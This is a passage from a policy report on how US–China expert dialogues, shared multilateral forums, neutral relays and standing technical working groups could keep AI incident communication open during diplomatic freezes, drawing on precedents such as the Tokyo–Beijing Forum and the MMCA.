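After Pelosi's visit, Beijing suspended the official contacts on its list, but the ministry's announcement did not mention unofficial ones. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue outlasted the freeze. It held fourteen rounds in less than seven years, an average of about two a year, but there could still have been a gap of many months between rounds. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, admit that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly" as strategic differences grew. China also kept its pandemic quarantine for travellers until January 2023, so a missed meeting in autumn 2022 would not have shown that Beijing had forbidden it.

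The nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024 are weaker evidence that experts keep talking when governments do not than is sometimes claimed. They were the first of their kind in five years, and the experts resumed them after relations had improved, four months after Biden and Xi had met at Woodside and officials had held their own nuclear talks. *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years*, a Reuters story published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that unofficial discussions of broader security and energy questions had restarted after the pandemic, but only the Shanghai meeting dealt with nuclear weapons in detail.

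The July 2024 halt to official arms-control talks offers slightly better evidence. Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice that September, and Yao signed their statement. But Beijing had broken off nuclear talks, so this shows only that the dispute did not spread to a meeting of scientists on another subject. The nuclear experts in Shanghai had planned another round for 2025, according to NEXTA's *US and Beijing hold talks on ‘nuclear’ issue*, but they made that plan before the halt, so it doesn't show that the series survived.

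In the months after the December 2025 arms package, unofficial work continued, including the biosecurity statement and further Brookings–Tsinghua work. The Asia Society dialogue also took place while the Pentagon's policy chief was still waiting for permission to visit. But Beijing had spared most official contacts too, so this was an easy test of whether unofficial ones could survive.

The US National Academy of Sciences has the longest record. Its committee on arms control has held discussions with a group of Chinese scientists since 1988. Some of the Chinese members had worked on China's nuclear weapons, and several of the Americans had advised presidents. In 2008 the two sides published a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms. By then the relationship had been through the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the missile crisis of 1995–96 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

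The exchange has lasted for decades, which is good evidence that scientists can restart talks easily, because they still know one another after their governments change. It is much weaker evidence that they could meet in the month after a visit like Pelosi's, because the Academy publishes little about individual sessions, and a series can miss a year and still look continuous afterwards.

### The Tokyo–Beijing Forum

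The clearest evidence against the claim comes from Japan. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a conflict over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition that would allow its forces to fight. Beijing demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. Ten days later the Japanese think tank Genron NPO announced that its Chinese partner had asked to postpone the Tokyo–Beijing Forum, an annual meeting of politicians, business people and scholars.

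The two organisations had held the forum since 2005, and its Japanese organiser pointed out that earlier disputes had never stopped it. In its letter, the Chinese partner blamed Takaichi for undermining the atmosphere for normal exchanges, according to Jiji Press's *Tokyo-Beijing Forum Postponed Following PM Takaichi's Taiwan Remark* (2025). Chinese ministries give much the same reason for refusing official talks.

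The similarity is unsurprising because the Chinese partner, the China International Communications Group, is a state publisher. PR Newswire's *20th Beijing-Tokyo Forum opens in Tokyo* (2024) reported that the 2024 forum drew more than 400 people and had the support of China's State Council Information Office and Japan's foreign ministry. It was unofficial mainly in that its speakers did not negotiate. Beijing could postpone the forum with one letter, and its size made the postponement a strong signal.

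The Chinese partner also held back the results of a joint opinion poll. Jiji Press' *Announcement of Japan-China Survey Results Put Off Again* (2025) reported that this was the second delay. The results were originally due on 4 November, before Takaichi's remark, so the remark cannot have caused the first delay.

The freeze also reached people less connected to diplomacy. Shi reported in *Japanese business leaders shelve annual China trip as tensions mount* that about 200 Japanese business leaders had postponed their annual trip to China, the first such delay in more than a decade. Almost a year later, the organisers of the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's main security conference, left out researchers from Japan's defence ministry institute who had attended in 2025, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese site Guancha. They did admit private figures such as the former prime minister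 Yukio Hatoyama, according to Sing Tao Daily, so they were treating researchers on a government payroll as officials.

Japanese and Chinese experts met in Shanghai on 27 and 28 November 2026. *Japan, China Experts Engage in Direct Dialogue in Shanghai* (2026) reported that ten Japanese and about 20 Chinese took part in what Genron NPO called the first face-to-face talks of their kind since the remark. The forum itself has still not taken place. Lianhe Zaobao's *中日专家上海举行战略对话* (2026) reported that the Shanghai meeting was closed to the public and that Genron NPO had a different Chinese partner, a think tank under Shanghai's city government.

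Chinese scholars used the meeting to criticise Japan's position on Taiwan. Their institute's website had still not mentioned the meeting when another Lianhe Zaobao report appeared. Takaichi had failed to get a formal meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the week before, so the experts resumed talks before the leaders did. But the experts had been unable to meet in person for more than a year, and any work on AI terms or testing would have become badly outdated in that time.

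Beijing might treat American scholars more gently than Japanese ones. Biden said several times as president that American forces would defend Taiwan, and Beijing did not respond on this scale. Likely reasons for the difference include China's memory of Japanese occupation and Japan's smaller power. The episode still shows that a Taiwan dispute can disrupt unofficial dialogue. It also suggests that a dialogue is vulnerable when it is a large public meeting in Beijing with a state body as the only Chinese host.

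### Two closures that began in Washington

In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) began an exchange with their Chinese counterpart, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics. They worked on ways to verify arms-control agreements and protect nuclear material from theft. In 1998 they demonstrated protection equipment together in Beijing. The work was technical, useful to both countries and unrelated to Taiwan.

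It ended within about a year because of accusations of espionage. In May 1999, a congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. After that, American laboratories could hardly keep hosting Chinese weapons scientists. The embassy bombing that month left Beijing with little wish to continue either.

AI exchanges face the same danger. American companies already accuse Chinese developers of copying their models by training on the models' answers, and a leak or theft traced to one delegate could abruptly end a dialogue. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* advises caution about subjects that might reveal a country's offensive capabilities. The safest technical subjects are therefore test methods and published results. Jointly testing an unreleased model would probably teach the delegates more, but it would give critics in both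 capitals an easy reason to close the exchange.

Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue had run for some fifteen years when a single budget decision ended it in 2019. The Trump administration withdrew its funding, and neither Taiwan nor a Chinese freeze was the cause. Washington was then pressing China to join official arms-control negotiations and Beijing was refusing, so American officials may have thought the unofficial talks gave Beijing a substitute. Santoro of Pacific Forum organised a meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 to try to revive the dialogue.

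### What unofficial talks cannot do

No scholar can promise that a government will share a warning or restrain its forces. Edelman makes this point himself, as did the State Department when it called the Shanghai meeting useful but no substitute for official talks. A Chinese delegate's private assurance that an attack was an accident might help American analysts who knew the delegate well. It could also be wrong, since the delegate would probably know less than the security services.

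These dialogues are also too slow for a crisis. Two rounds a year can't deal with an incident that develops in hours. Progress is uneven too, and Hass describes meetings where nothing seemed to move, followed by sudden advances. That is tolerable for work on a glossary, but in a crisis nobody would know whether the next conversation would produce anything.

Travel has also become harder, especially for the engineers whose knowledge is most needed in these dialogues. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal secrets. Many employees of Chinese universities and state bodies also need permission to go abroad. The authorities could freeze a dialogue without announcing it by ordering that this permission be refused, and the absences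 would look like individual scheduling problems.

American visa rules also create obstacles. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support their country's military. It covers student and exchange visas, which a delegate to a two-day meeting would not normally use. But consular officers can hold up applications from people in sensitive fields for extra checks, and the delay can cause a delegate to miss the meeting.

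Americans also hesitate to go to China. In 2025 Chinese authorities prevented an employee of the US patent office from leaving the country, which made other travellers nervous. China's revised counter-espionage law of 2023 covers any documents or data related to national security, wording vague enough to worry someone carrying notes on AI accidents. Companies often forbid staff to take their normal laptops on these trips. As a result, delegations may include many retired diplomats but very few people who have trained a large model.

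Chinese participants' closeness to the state makes the talks worthwhile, because a scholar with no connections could not carry a message to the government, but it also allows the state to stop the talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* notes that Chinese experts' published views are not official policy but help to shape the domestic debate. Americans will therefore be misled if they treat these views as policy or dismiss them as propaganda. American delegations have a milder form of the problem, since former officials who hope to return to government may be careful about what they concede.

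### Choices that make a dialogue harder to stop

Third-country venues ease several of these difficulties. Brookings and Tsinghua have used them from early on, and other American and Chinese AI experts met in Thailand in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Meeting in a country such as Singapore or Switzerland removes the need for an American or Chinese visa and spares both sides the embarrassment of hosting each other during a crisis. It does not help a Chinese delegate whose employer refuses permission to travel, so the organisers should agree in advance that a small group, perhaps three people from each side, will speak by video if the full meeting cannot go ahead. The group would have to keep the subject simple, because both sides would assume that someone was listening.

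Funding should come from more than one country and more than one kind of donor. Foundation money protected the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue from the sort of decision that stopped Pacific Forum's dialogue, but foundations also lose interest, and some American politicians distrust private diplomacy with China. Chinese law requires foreign non-profit organisations to register or find an approved partner to operate there, so a Chinese institution should pay its own side's costs where it can, which also gives Beijing a small stake in the series. A reserve for two meetings would keep the series going while the organisers replaced a donor.

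The organisers should fix dates at least two rounds ahead. An unofficial series with no next date can lapse, as the official Geneva talks did. If the next meeting is already scheduled, a Chinese host who wants to pull back has to postpone it, and the Americans can ask for a new date. A fixed calendar will not stop a government that is determined to call off a meeting in protest, as the Tokyo–Beijing Forum showed, so the meetings should be small and private enough that cancelling one would not make news.

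Two Chinese partners would be better than one, because either could host a meeting if the other came under pressure. When the state publisher would not go ahead with Genron NPO, a Shanghai institute eventually did. For AI, a university centre and a technical institute could share the work from the start. An order from senior leaders would still bind both, but many postponements probably come from cautious managers guessing what their superiors want, and managers at a second partner in another city might guess differently.

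Naming an official in each capital to receive the experts' reports is the easiest improvement and the one most likely to give the talks practical value. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that help govern advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for diplomacy with China on its risks. China has a similar problem. A good paper on incident reporting could easily reach six offices without anyone being responsible for reading it. Each government should name a post, rather than a person, whose holder receives the delegation's report within two weeks and tells the experts which points to pursue.

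This arrangement could continue during a freeze because it involves no official contact between the two countries. The American delegates would report to an American official and the Chinese delegates to a Chinese one. Beijing could keep its ban on meeting American officials and still hear what American experts thought had gone wrong with an AI system. But it would have to let its own experts attend, and the Japanese case casts most doubt on that condition.

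Delegates should also agree beforehand on what they will not do in a crisis. If an official alert went unanswered, an American might be tempted to message a Chinese colleague to ask whether anyone had read it. A private message about a security incident could bring the colleague under suspicion, and after one arrest few Chinese engineers would want to join the next delegation. The American might get a useful answer by instead sending the question through both institutions, in wording agreed before the crisis.

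## Placing the talks inside multilateral forums

When Beijing stops meeting American officials, both governments still go to the United Nations, the G20 and APEC, because they have business there with other countries. Their officials can talk in a side room without either side travelling to see the other. A government that boycotted a whole forum to protest against one country would lose far more than by cancelling a bilateral meeting, and would annoy dozens of governments uninvolved in the dispute. But either government can refuse a side meeting and lose almost nothing, so the method works only if delegates talk once they are there.

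### What delegates did during past freezes

The table lists occasions when American and Chinese officials attended the same event during a freeze.

| Occasion | Time since the trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asian security forum, Brunei, August 1995 | 8 weeks | Foreign ministers met |
| UN anniversary, New York, October 1995 | Over 4 months | Presidents met |
| Asian foreign ministers, Phnom Penh, August 2022 | 2 days | No meeting |
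| UN General Assembly, New York, September 2022 | 7 weeks | Foreign ministers met |
| COP27, Egypt, November 2022 | 3 months | Climate envoys talked, at first informally |
| G20, Bali, November 2022 | Over 3 months | Presidents met |
| Defence ministers, Cambodia, November 2022 | Over 3 months | Ministers met |
| Security conference, Singapore, June 2023 | 10 months | Defence ministers shook hands; Beijing refused a meeting |
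| Five nuclear powers, Cairo, June 2023 | 10 months | Experts met |
| Defence ministers, Laos, November 2024 | Under a month | Beijing refused a meeting |
| Five nuclear powers, Dubai, December 2024 | Almost 5 months | Experts met |

The UN climate conference COP27 is the closest precedent for AI, because Beijing had frozen climate talks with Washington. John Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, who had known each other for years, talked informally in the first week, while Xie told reporters that Washington had closed the door on formal talks. On 14 November, the day before the G20 summit opened in Bali, Biden and Xi met there for about three hours and agreed to resume climate cooperation. Kerry and Xie could then call their conversations formal. Xie spoke at a methane meeting that the Americans had helped organise, and he said before leaving Egypt that he and Kerry would keep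 meeting.

Because their first conversations were called informal, the two envoys could discuss the subject while talks on it were still suspended. The presidents ended the suspension, so COP27 was only part of the reason talks resumed. But the envoys were already in Egypt and could act on the decision within days. Military talks took much longer to restart after the Woodside summit.

A UN anniversary also helped the two sides meet in 1995. Jiang Zemin wanted a state visit to Washington with full honours, and Bill Clinton would not give him one, so they met in New York, where Jiang was attending the anniversary events.

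The same method failed when the danger was most immediate. On 5 August 2022, the day Beijing published its eight measures, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi were both at meetings of Asian foreign ministers in Phnom Penh but held no separate talks. Wang and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, left the room when their Japanese colleague began to speak. In Singapore the following June, Lloyd Austin shook hands with China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, at a conference dinner. The two did not hold talks, even after a Chinese warship crossed about 140 metres in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait the next day, while both ministers were still at the conference.

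Most of the successful meetings at shared forums came months after the event that triggered the crisis. Brunei in 1995 is a partial exception, since the foreign ministers met there less than two weeks after China fired its first missiles. Shared forums have therefore helped officials resume contact earlier than they might have, but they are a poor way to reach Beijing in the first days of a crisis.

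The five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer a better precedent for technical work. Their officials meet regularly under a rotating chair, although most of the meetings have been held only at expert level since Russia invaded Ukraine. Washington convened a meeting in Cairo while Beijing was refusing military talks. China took the chair in August 2024, the month after it suspended nuclear consultations with Washington, and convened a meeting in Dubai. Beijing evidently did not regard meeting Americans in a group of five as a concession on arms sales. Experts at these meetings mainly explain their own governments' nuclear policies, so the meetings are weak evidence that they would share news of an accident.

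### The AI forums in late 2026

COP27 worked partly because each government sent the official who ran its climate diplomacy. Who attends varies widely across the AI forums, and two of them do not include both countries.

| Forum | Do both countries belong? | What it may discuss | How often it meets | Could it carry an urgent message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts from both, in a personal capacity | Non-military AI | One report a year | No |
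| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | Non-military AI | Up to two days a year | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Only the United States | Testing methods | About twice a year | Not to Beijing |
| AI summits | Yes | Whatever the host chooses | About once a year | No |
| Military AI summits | Both attend | Military AI | Three since 2023 | No |
| APEC | Yes, with Taiwan | The economy, including AI | Many meetings a year | Only in person, if officials are there |
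| G20 | Yes | Whatever the host chooses | Leaders once a year | Only in person, if officials are there |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Only China | AI development and governance | New | Not to Washington |

#### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A meeting that large is unsuitable for discussing an accident, but a small group can talk privately on its sidelines without attracting much attention.

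The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. That would exclude intrusions into military networks, the hardest case for an incident line. A separate General Assembly text on military AI recognises the importance of promoting dialogue at all levels but provides no emergency line.

American opposition is another problem. In February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the panel's membership and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China voted in favour, Newsday reported. The panel still includes Americans. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists two among the nominees.

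The United States also sent a representative to Geneva, but at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who spoke about economic growth and adoption. The Wolf Amendment covers her office, so a private meeting with Chinese diplomats could have raised a legal question.

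China's speaker was Jia Guide, its ambassador in Geneva, who spoke on "bridging AI divides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026). An ambassador can relay a message to his government, but he would not know how to contain a runaway AI agent. If either government wants to use the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, to work on incidents, it will have to add a specialist to its delegation.

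The Dialogue may not hold a third session. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants pointed out that its mandate currently covers only one more meeting, while the panel has three years. The General Assembly can renew both when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement they came from. Before then, the second session's chairs have to consult governments on priorities for AI governance, and the US or China could use those consultations to propose common terms for incidents.

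The panel may be more useful for that purpose because it does not negotiate. It can set up working groups and publish short thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in its first report because they feared politicising the evidence. The planned briefs cover the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. A brief on what counts as an AI incident would fit the mandate, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to sign it.

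#### Two clubs with different members

AI testing specialists meet in a network that includes the United States but not China. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The specialists are competent and meet often enough to know one another, with gatherings in San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026.

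Admitting China to the network of AI safety institutes would bring the right engineers together, but it would be politically difficult. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* warned that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government despite its importance to advanced AI. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, CAISI, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

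Chinese institutions can still use what the network publishes. Its first guide to good practice explains how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable and decide what to record. If a Chinese laboratory followed the guide, American specialists could understand its results much more easily, without anyone first having to agree on membership.

China has meanwhile set up its own AI governance body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders and describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside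 the UN. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier proposal by Xi (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought WAICO was mostly for show and lacked clear commitments. No Western country has joined. It might spread a warning to developing countries that use Chinese models, but it offers no way to reach Washington.

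Washington's nearest equivalent is Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the summer. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement, so Beijing is unlikely to treat the partnership as neutral. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, having joined Pax Silica weeks before it helped found WAICO in July. It could host a quiet meeting, but its close ties with Beijing and Moscow might make American officials hesitate to trust it with details of a security flaw.

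#### Summits

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when the United States and China signed the same declaration on dangerous AI. China attended the ministerial session in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign its statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed and the United States refused. Both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi a year later, although the head of the American delegation told the meeting that his government rejected global governance of AI.

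These summits attract people who know about incidents. CAISI planned to continue its testing discussions in New Delhi. At a session there, OECD head Mathias Cormann called for coordinated transparency and incident reporting, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027, which makes it a promising place for a small American–Chinese meeting. But the series has no permanent secretariat and each host changes the theme, so nobody is responsible for following up.

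The separate summits on military AI have lost their two most important signatories, the United States and China. Both endorsed the first call to action, in The Hague in February 2023. Only the United States supported the Seoul document in September 2024, and neither signed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Their officials still attended. A government that dislikes a joint text can keep attending as long as it isn't required to sign it, which is a reason to keep any side meeting separate from the summit's declaration.

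#### APEC and the G20

Trump and Xi have used these economic forums more than any body devoted to AI. In October 2025 Trump met Xi in South Korea during the APEC gatherings but left before the leaders' meeting. Both attended this year's APEC summit in Shenzhen. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported that Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the G20 on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites people familiar with the plans as saying that Washington had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

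APEC would be more useful to officials below the presidents, because it brings them together all year. Tanner and colleagues list a ministerial meeting on digital matters and AI in July, followed the next day by an AI forum that the Cyberspace Administration of China hosted. Elmgren and Koh proposed this regulator as one end of an incident line. If CAISI sent a specialist to such an event, the two offices could meet without either government announcing a bilateral visit. Officials could also meet during the leaders' week, since APEC (2026) scheduled senior officials' meetings from 14 November, five days before the presidents met.

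In 2026 the hosts were China (APEC) and the United States (G20), which weakened the advantage of neutral ground. A host can also keep participants out. Menéndez's *G20 en Doral* reports that South Africa, a founding member of the G20, has no place at the Florida meeting. In 2027 both forums are due to return to third countries, APEC to Vietnam and the G20 to Britain.

### Problems that follow the two countries into the room

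APEC shows how a dispute over Taiwan can enter a forum. Taiwan has been a member since 1991, under the name "Chinese Taipei". Its envoy to Shenzhen was Acer founder Stan Shih, who said he would "actively" engage with other members. Reuters' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026) called the event potentially fraught because relations between Taipei and Beijing were tense. If American AI officials met Shih's delegation, Beijing might respond by canceling its own meeting with them later that day.

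Taiwan's absence from other bodies is a problem. Taiwan is not a UN member, and Beijing opposes its participation in most UN work. The island makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and an incident could easily start or spread there. If a UN office distributed warnings, Taipei would have to get them from a friendly government. Washington should arrange to pass them on itself and should not ask the forum to list Taiwan as a recipient, because a dispute over Taiwan's status could block the warning system for everyone.

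An audience also encourages delegates to make speeches. In Geneva, the American delegate promoted adoption and the Chinese delegate sympathised with developing countries, both easy ways to win friends. In the written consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN digital office's account of the chairs' summary, lists AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries as the first two areas of agreement. China would welcome such an agenda and could use it to avoid awkward questions about its laboratories. Washington could avoid such questions too, by citing its objection to the UN.

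Large groups of countries are slow to reach consensus, but this matters less if the side meeting doesn't need their approval. A more serious problem is that large forums depend on the US–China relationship they are supposed to protect. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) makes this point in its title. Participants in the Tanner discussion likewise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US–China cooperation on particular problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

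An AI channel should not depend on a single forum, because governments can withdraw from forums. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave the UN climate convention, so the setting Kerry and Xie used in 2022 may not be available to their successors. The United States also left the World Health Organization that month.

### A standing side meeting

The simplest arrangement would be for the officials responsible for the incident line to meet for an hour or two whenever they attend the same event. They could choose four events a year, such as the UN Dialogue, the AI summit, an APEC technical meeting and the G20. With only one event a year, officials would wait an average of six months to meet after a crisis that began on a random date. Four evenly spaced events would cut the average to six weeks and the longest wait to three months. Real calendars are less regular, but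 the improvement would still be large.

Each side should send two or three people, including someone who supervises the duty officers. They would compare results from tests of the line, update contact details and discuss any notice that had caused confusion. Neither government should announce the meetings or issue a statement afterwards. During a freeze, the two sides could call the conversation informal, as Kerry and Xie did. Washington would need to choose delegates from an office the Wolf Amendment does not cover.

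Beijing could still tell its delegates to avoid the Americans, as it did with its defence ministers. The two governments should therefore use the side meeting for work that can wait and not rely on it for warnings.

### A neutral relay for urgent notices

A third party can pass messages between two governments that will not talk directly. Pakistan carried notes between the White House and Beijing before Henry Kissinger's secret visit to China in 1971. In January 2020, after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, the Swiss embassy in Tehran passed American messages to Iran over an encrypted fax line. The United States and Iran used this channel for several days while threatening each other in public.

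The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they need a relay much less than the United States and Iran do. Its main value would be political, because a Chinese officer could receive a warning without taking a call from an American. It could work as follows:

1. The sender submits the agreed form on the direct line and to the relay at the same time.
2. The relay records the time and forwards the form without opening it.
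3. The recipient's computer confirms delivery automatically, and the relay tells the sender.
4. The recipient may reply by the same route.

The automatic confirmation would show that the line worked, but not that anyone had read the warning. Encryption could hide the warning's contents from the relay's staff, but they would still know that one government had sent the other something urgent, and that alone could cause alarm if it leaked.

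The system for reporting nuclear accidents is one model that uses an international secretariat. Under a 1986 convention, written within months of the Chernobyl disaster, a country where an accident occurs must promptly notify the states it could affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency runs a round-the-clock emergency centre, and both the United States and China belong to the convention. No AI body has anything similar, and the US government's hostility to UN involvement makes a new body unlikely soon.

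Such a system is limited because a secretariat can ask a government for an answer but cannot compel one. The World Health Organization's rules require governments to acknowledge its questions about a suspected outbreak within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, but it did not receive information until 3 January.

A single country could start sooner. Switzerland has the most experience, and Singapore has good relations with both capitals and an AI institute whose staff could understand a technical notice. Either government would need to settle the arrangement with both sides during a calm period and test it monthly.

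The national computer security response teams of the United States and China already belong to FIRST, a global association for handling security incidents, as does a team from Taiwan. Their engineers can quickly exchange signs of an intrusion, but they cannot tell anyone whether a government ordered it. Politics also affects the association, which suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules.

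### A common incident form

Several countries could agree on an incident form before Washington and Beijing adopted it between themselves. According to FES, a German political foundation, a study discussed at a meeting in Geneva compared policies in the United States, China, the European Union and five other countries. It found them converging on measures including incident reporting, testing before release and protecting the weights of advanced models.

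The main obstacle is that the most developed classification comes from the OECD, which includes the United States but not China, and Beijing would be reluctant to adopt an OECD document. Singapore could publish a short version in English and Chinese, or the UN panel could use the same definitions in a brief. Similarly, China led the five nuclear powers in developing a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2015.

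The glossary was modest and took several years, so the AI version should be much smaller. Perhaps twenty terms, including "contained", "unauthorised" and "under investigation", would cover a first notice. Once the form was public, either government could use it on any line still open, including an embassy's, without asking the other to reopen talks.

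## Setting up standing technical working groups

A standing technical working group could write a common incident form, test it and correct it when it causes confusion. The same specialists from both governments would meet on fixed dates and work on one narrow task. Godek and Elmgren propose such a body for AI incidents, drawing on the experience of the MMCA. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep talks going when the talks are regular and narrow in scope and both sides see some value in them.

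A standing technical working group would probably outlast a political dialogue. Governments would be less tempted to freeze it because of its low profile, and a fixed calendar would make it harder to let lapse. Career staff also stay on after elections and remember what the two sides have already settled.

None of this protects the group if top leaders order it to stop meeting. A low profile can even hurt it, because few senior people will defend a meeting they have barely heard of.

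### The MMCA since 1998

A technical mandate can achieve little if the two sides disagree about the problem, as the MMCA shows. Defense Secretary William Cohen signed it in Beijing in January 1998, but it only arranged meetings on safety at sea and in the air. Kan calls this agreeing "to talk about talking". The agreement included no procedure for communicating in a crisis, so it was little help when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001 and China detained the American crew for 11 days.

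The two militaries took eight years to hold their first joint exercise under the MMCA, a search-and-rescue drill in 2006. Chinese officers wanted to discuss American surveillance near their coast, which the Americans considered a policy dispute, not a safety matter. In 2005 the two sides opened a separate policy dialogue to get the safety talks moving again. This was sensible, but it did not work quickly. The MMCA groups did not meet in 2007. When they met in Qingdao in February 2008, the Chinese delegation asked to bring policy differences back into the meetings, and the Americans refused.

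By 2010 the Chinese side was denying that accidents were possible. Kan reports that its officers blamed American operations for any risk, so in their view another collision would be the fault of the United States alone. A safety group could probably achieve little while one side held that position.

The talks became more useful after the two defence ministries agreed in 2014 and 2015 on rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, because officers could then compare recent encounters with an agreed standard. The rules did not prevent the meetings from being cancelled in 2022. But the group has settled into a routine since April 2024, when each side sent 18 officials to Honolulu, according to CNN (2024). At the November 2025 session, the officers reviewed typical encounters and exchanged ideas for the next year's topics, according to CGTN (2025), China's international broadcaster.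 U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes the May 2026 meeting as a discussion "between operators".

At that meeting, both sides agreed that good communication helps frontline troops avoid misjudging each other, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. This is quite different from China's position in 2010, although such a statement is easy for both sides to make.

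The latest session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, and the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The delegates agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The Chinese navy said the meetings aimed to carry out the consensus between the two heads of state. This wording is standard, but it fairly describes why the officers were there, and they would probably stop meeting if Xi changed his mind.

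### The economic and financial groups of 2023

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and He Lifeng set up two working groups in September 2023, when relations were recovering from the balloon dispute. The Economic Working Group paired the Treasury with China's finance ministry, and the Financial Working Group paired it with the People's Bank of China, the central bank. The groups met every two or three months.

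The financial group did the kind of work an AI group would need to do. Its members ran an exercise on the failure of a very large bank. In Shanghai in August 2024, they also exchanged lists of people to contact if a financial institution got into serious trouble, which both sides could find useful without trusting each other's intentions.

The financial group also passed a modest test when tensions rose over Taiwan. President Lai stopped in Hawaii and Guam on a Pacific tour that ended in early December 2024, and China sent a large fleet into the waters around Taiwan. The group met in Nanjing soon afterwards.

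The change of government in Washington damaged the groups more than tensions over Taiwan did. Neither side announced another session in the months after Trump took office in January 2025, and from May the trade consultations between Bessent and He took over much of the economic agenda. Most of the career staff remained, but the minister who had created the groups was gone and her successor had other priorities. Permanent staff can therefore keep a group competent, but they can't ensure that it continues to meet.

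### What continued between Taipei and Beijing after 2016

Taiwan and China are a harsher test because their political relationship broke down completely. Between 2008 and 2015, two semi-official bodies, Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and China's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits, signed more than twenty agreements on subjects such as flights, crime, food safety and disease. Tsai Ing-wen became president in May 2016 and declined to endorse the "1992 Consensus", a formula under which both sides accept that there is one China. The following month, Beijing announced that it had suspended the official communication channels.

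The agreements stayed in force, and some work under them continued. Airlines kept flying between the two sides. Police and courts still passed each other some documents and requests, but cooperated less than before. On 14 February 2024, two Chinese men drowned near the Taiwanese island of Kinmen after Taiwan's coast guard chased their speedboat, which led to months of angry negotiation. Yet when a Chinese fishing boat capsized in the same waters four weeks later, the Chinese authorities asked Taiwan for help, and Taiwan's coast guard joined the search.

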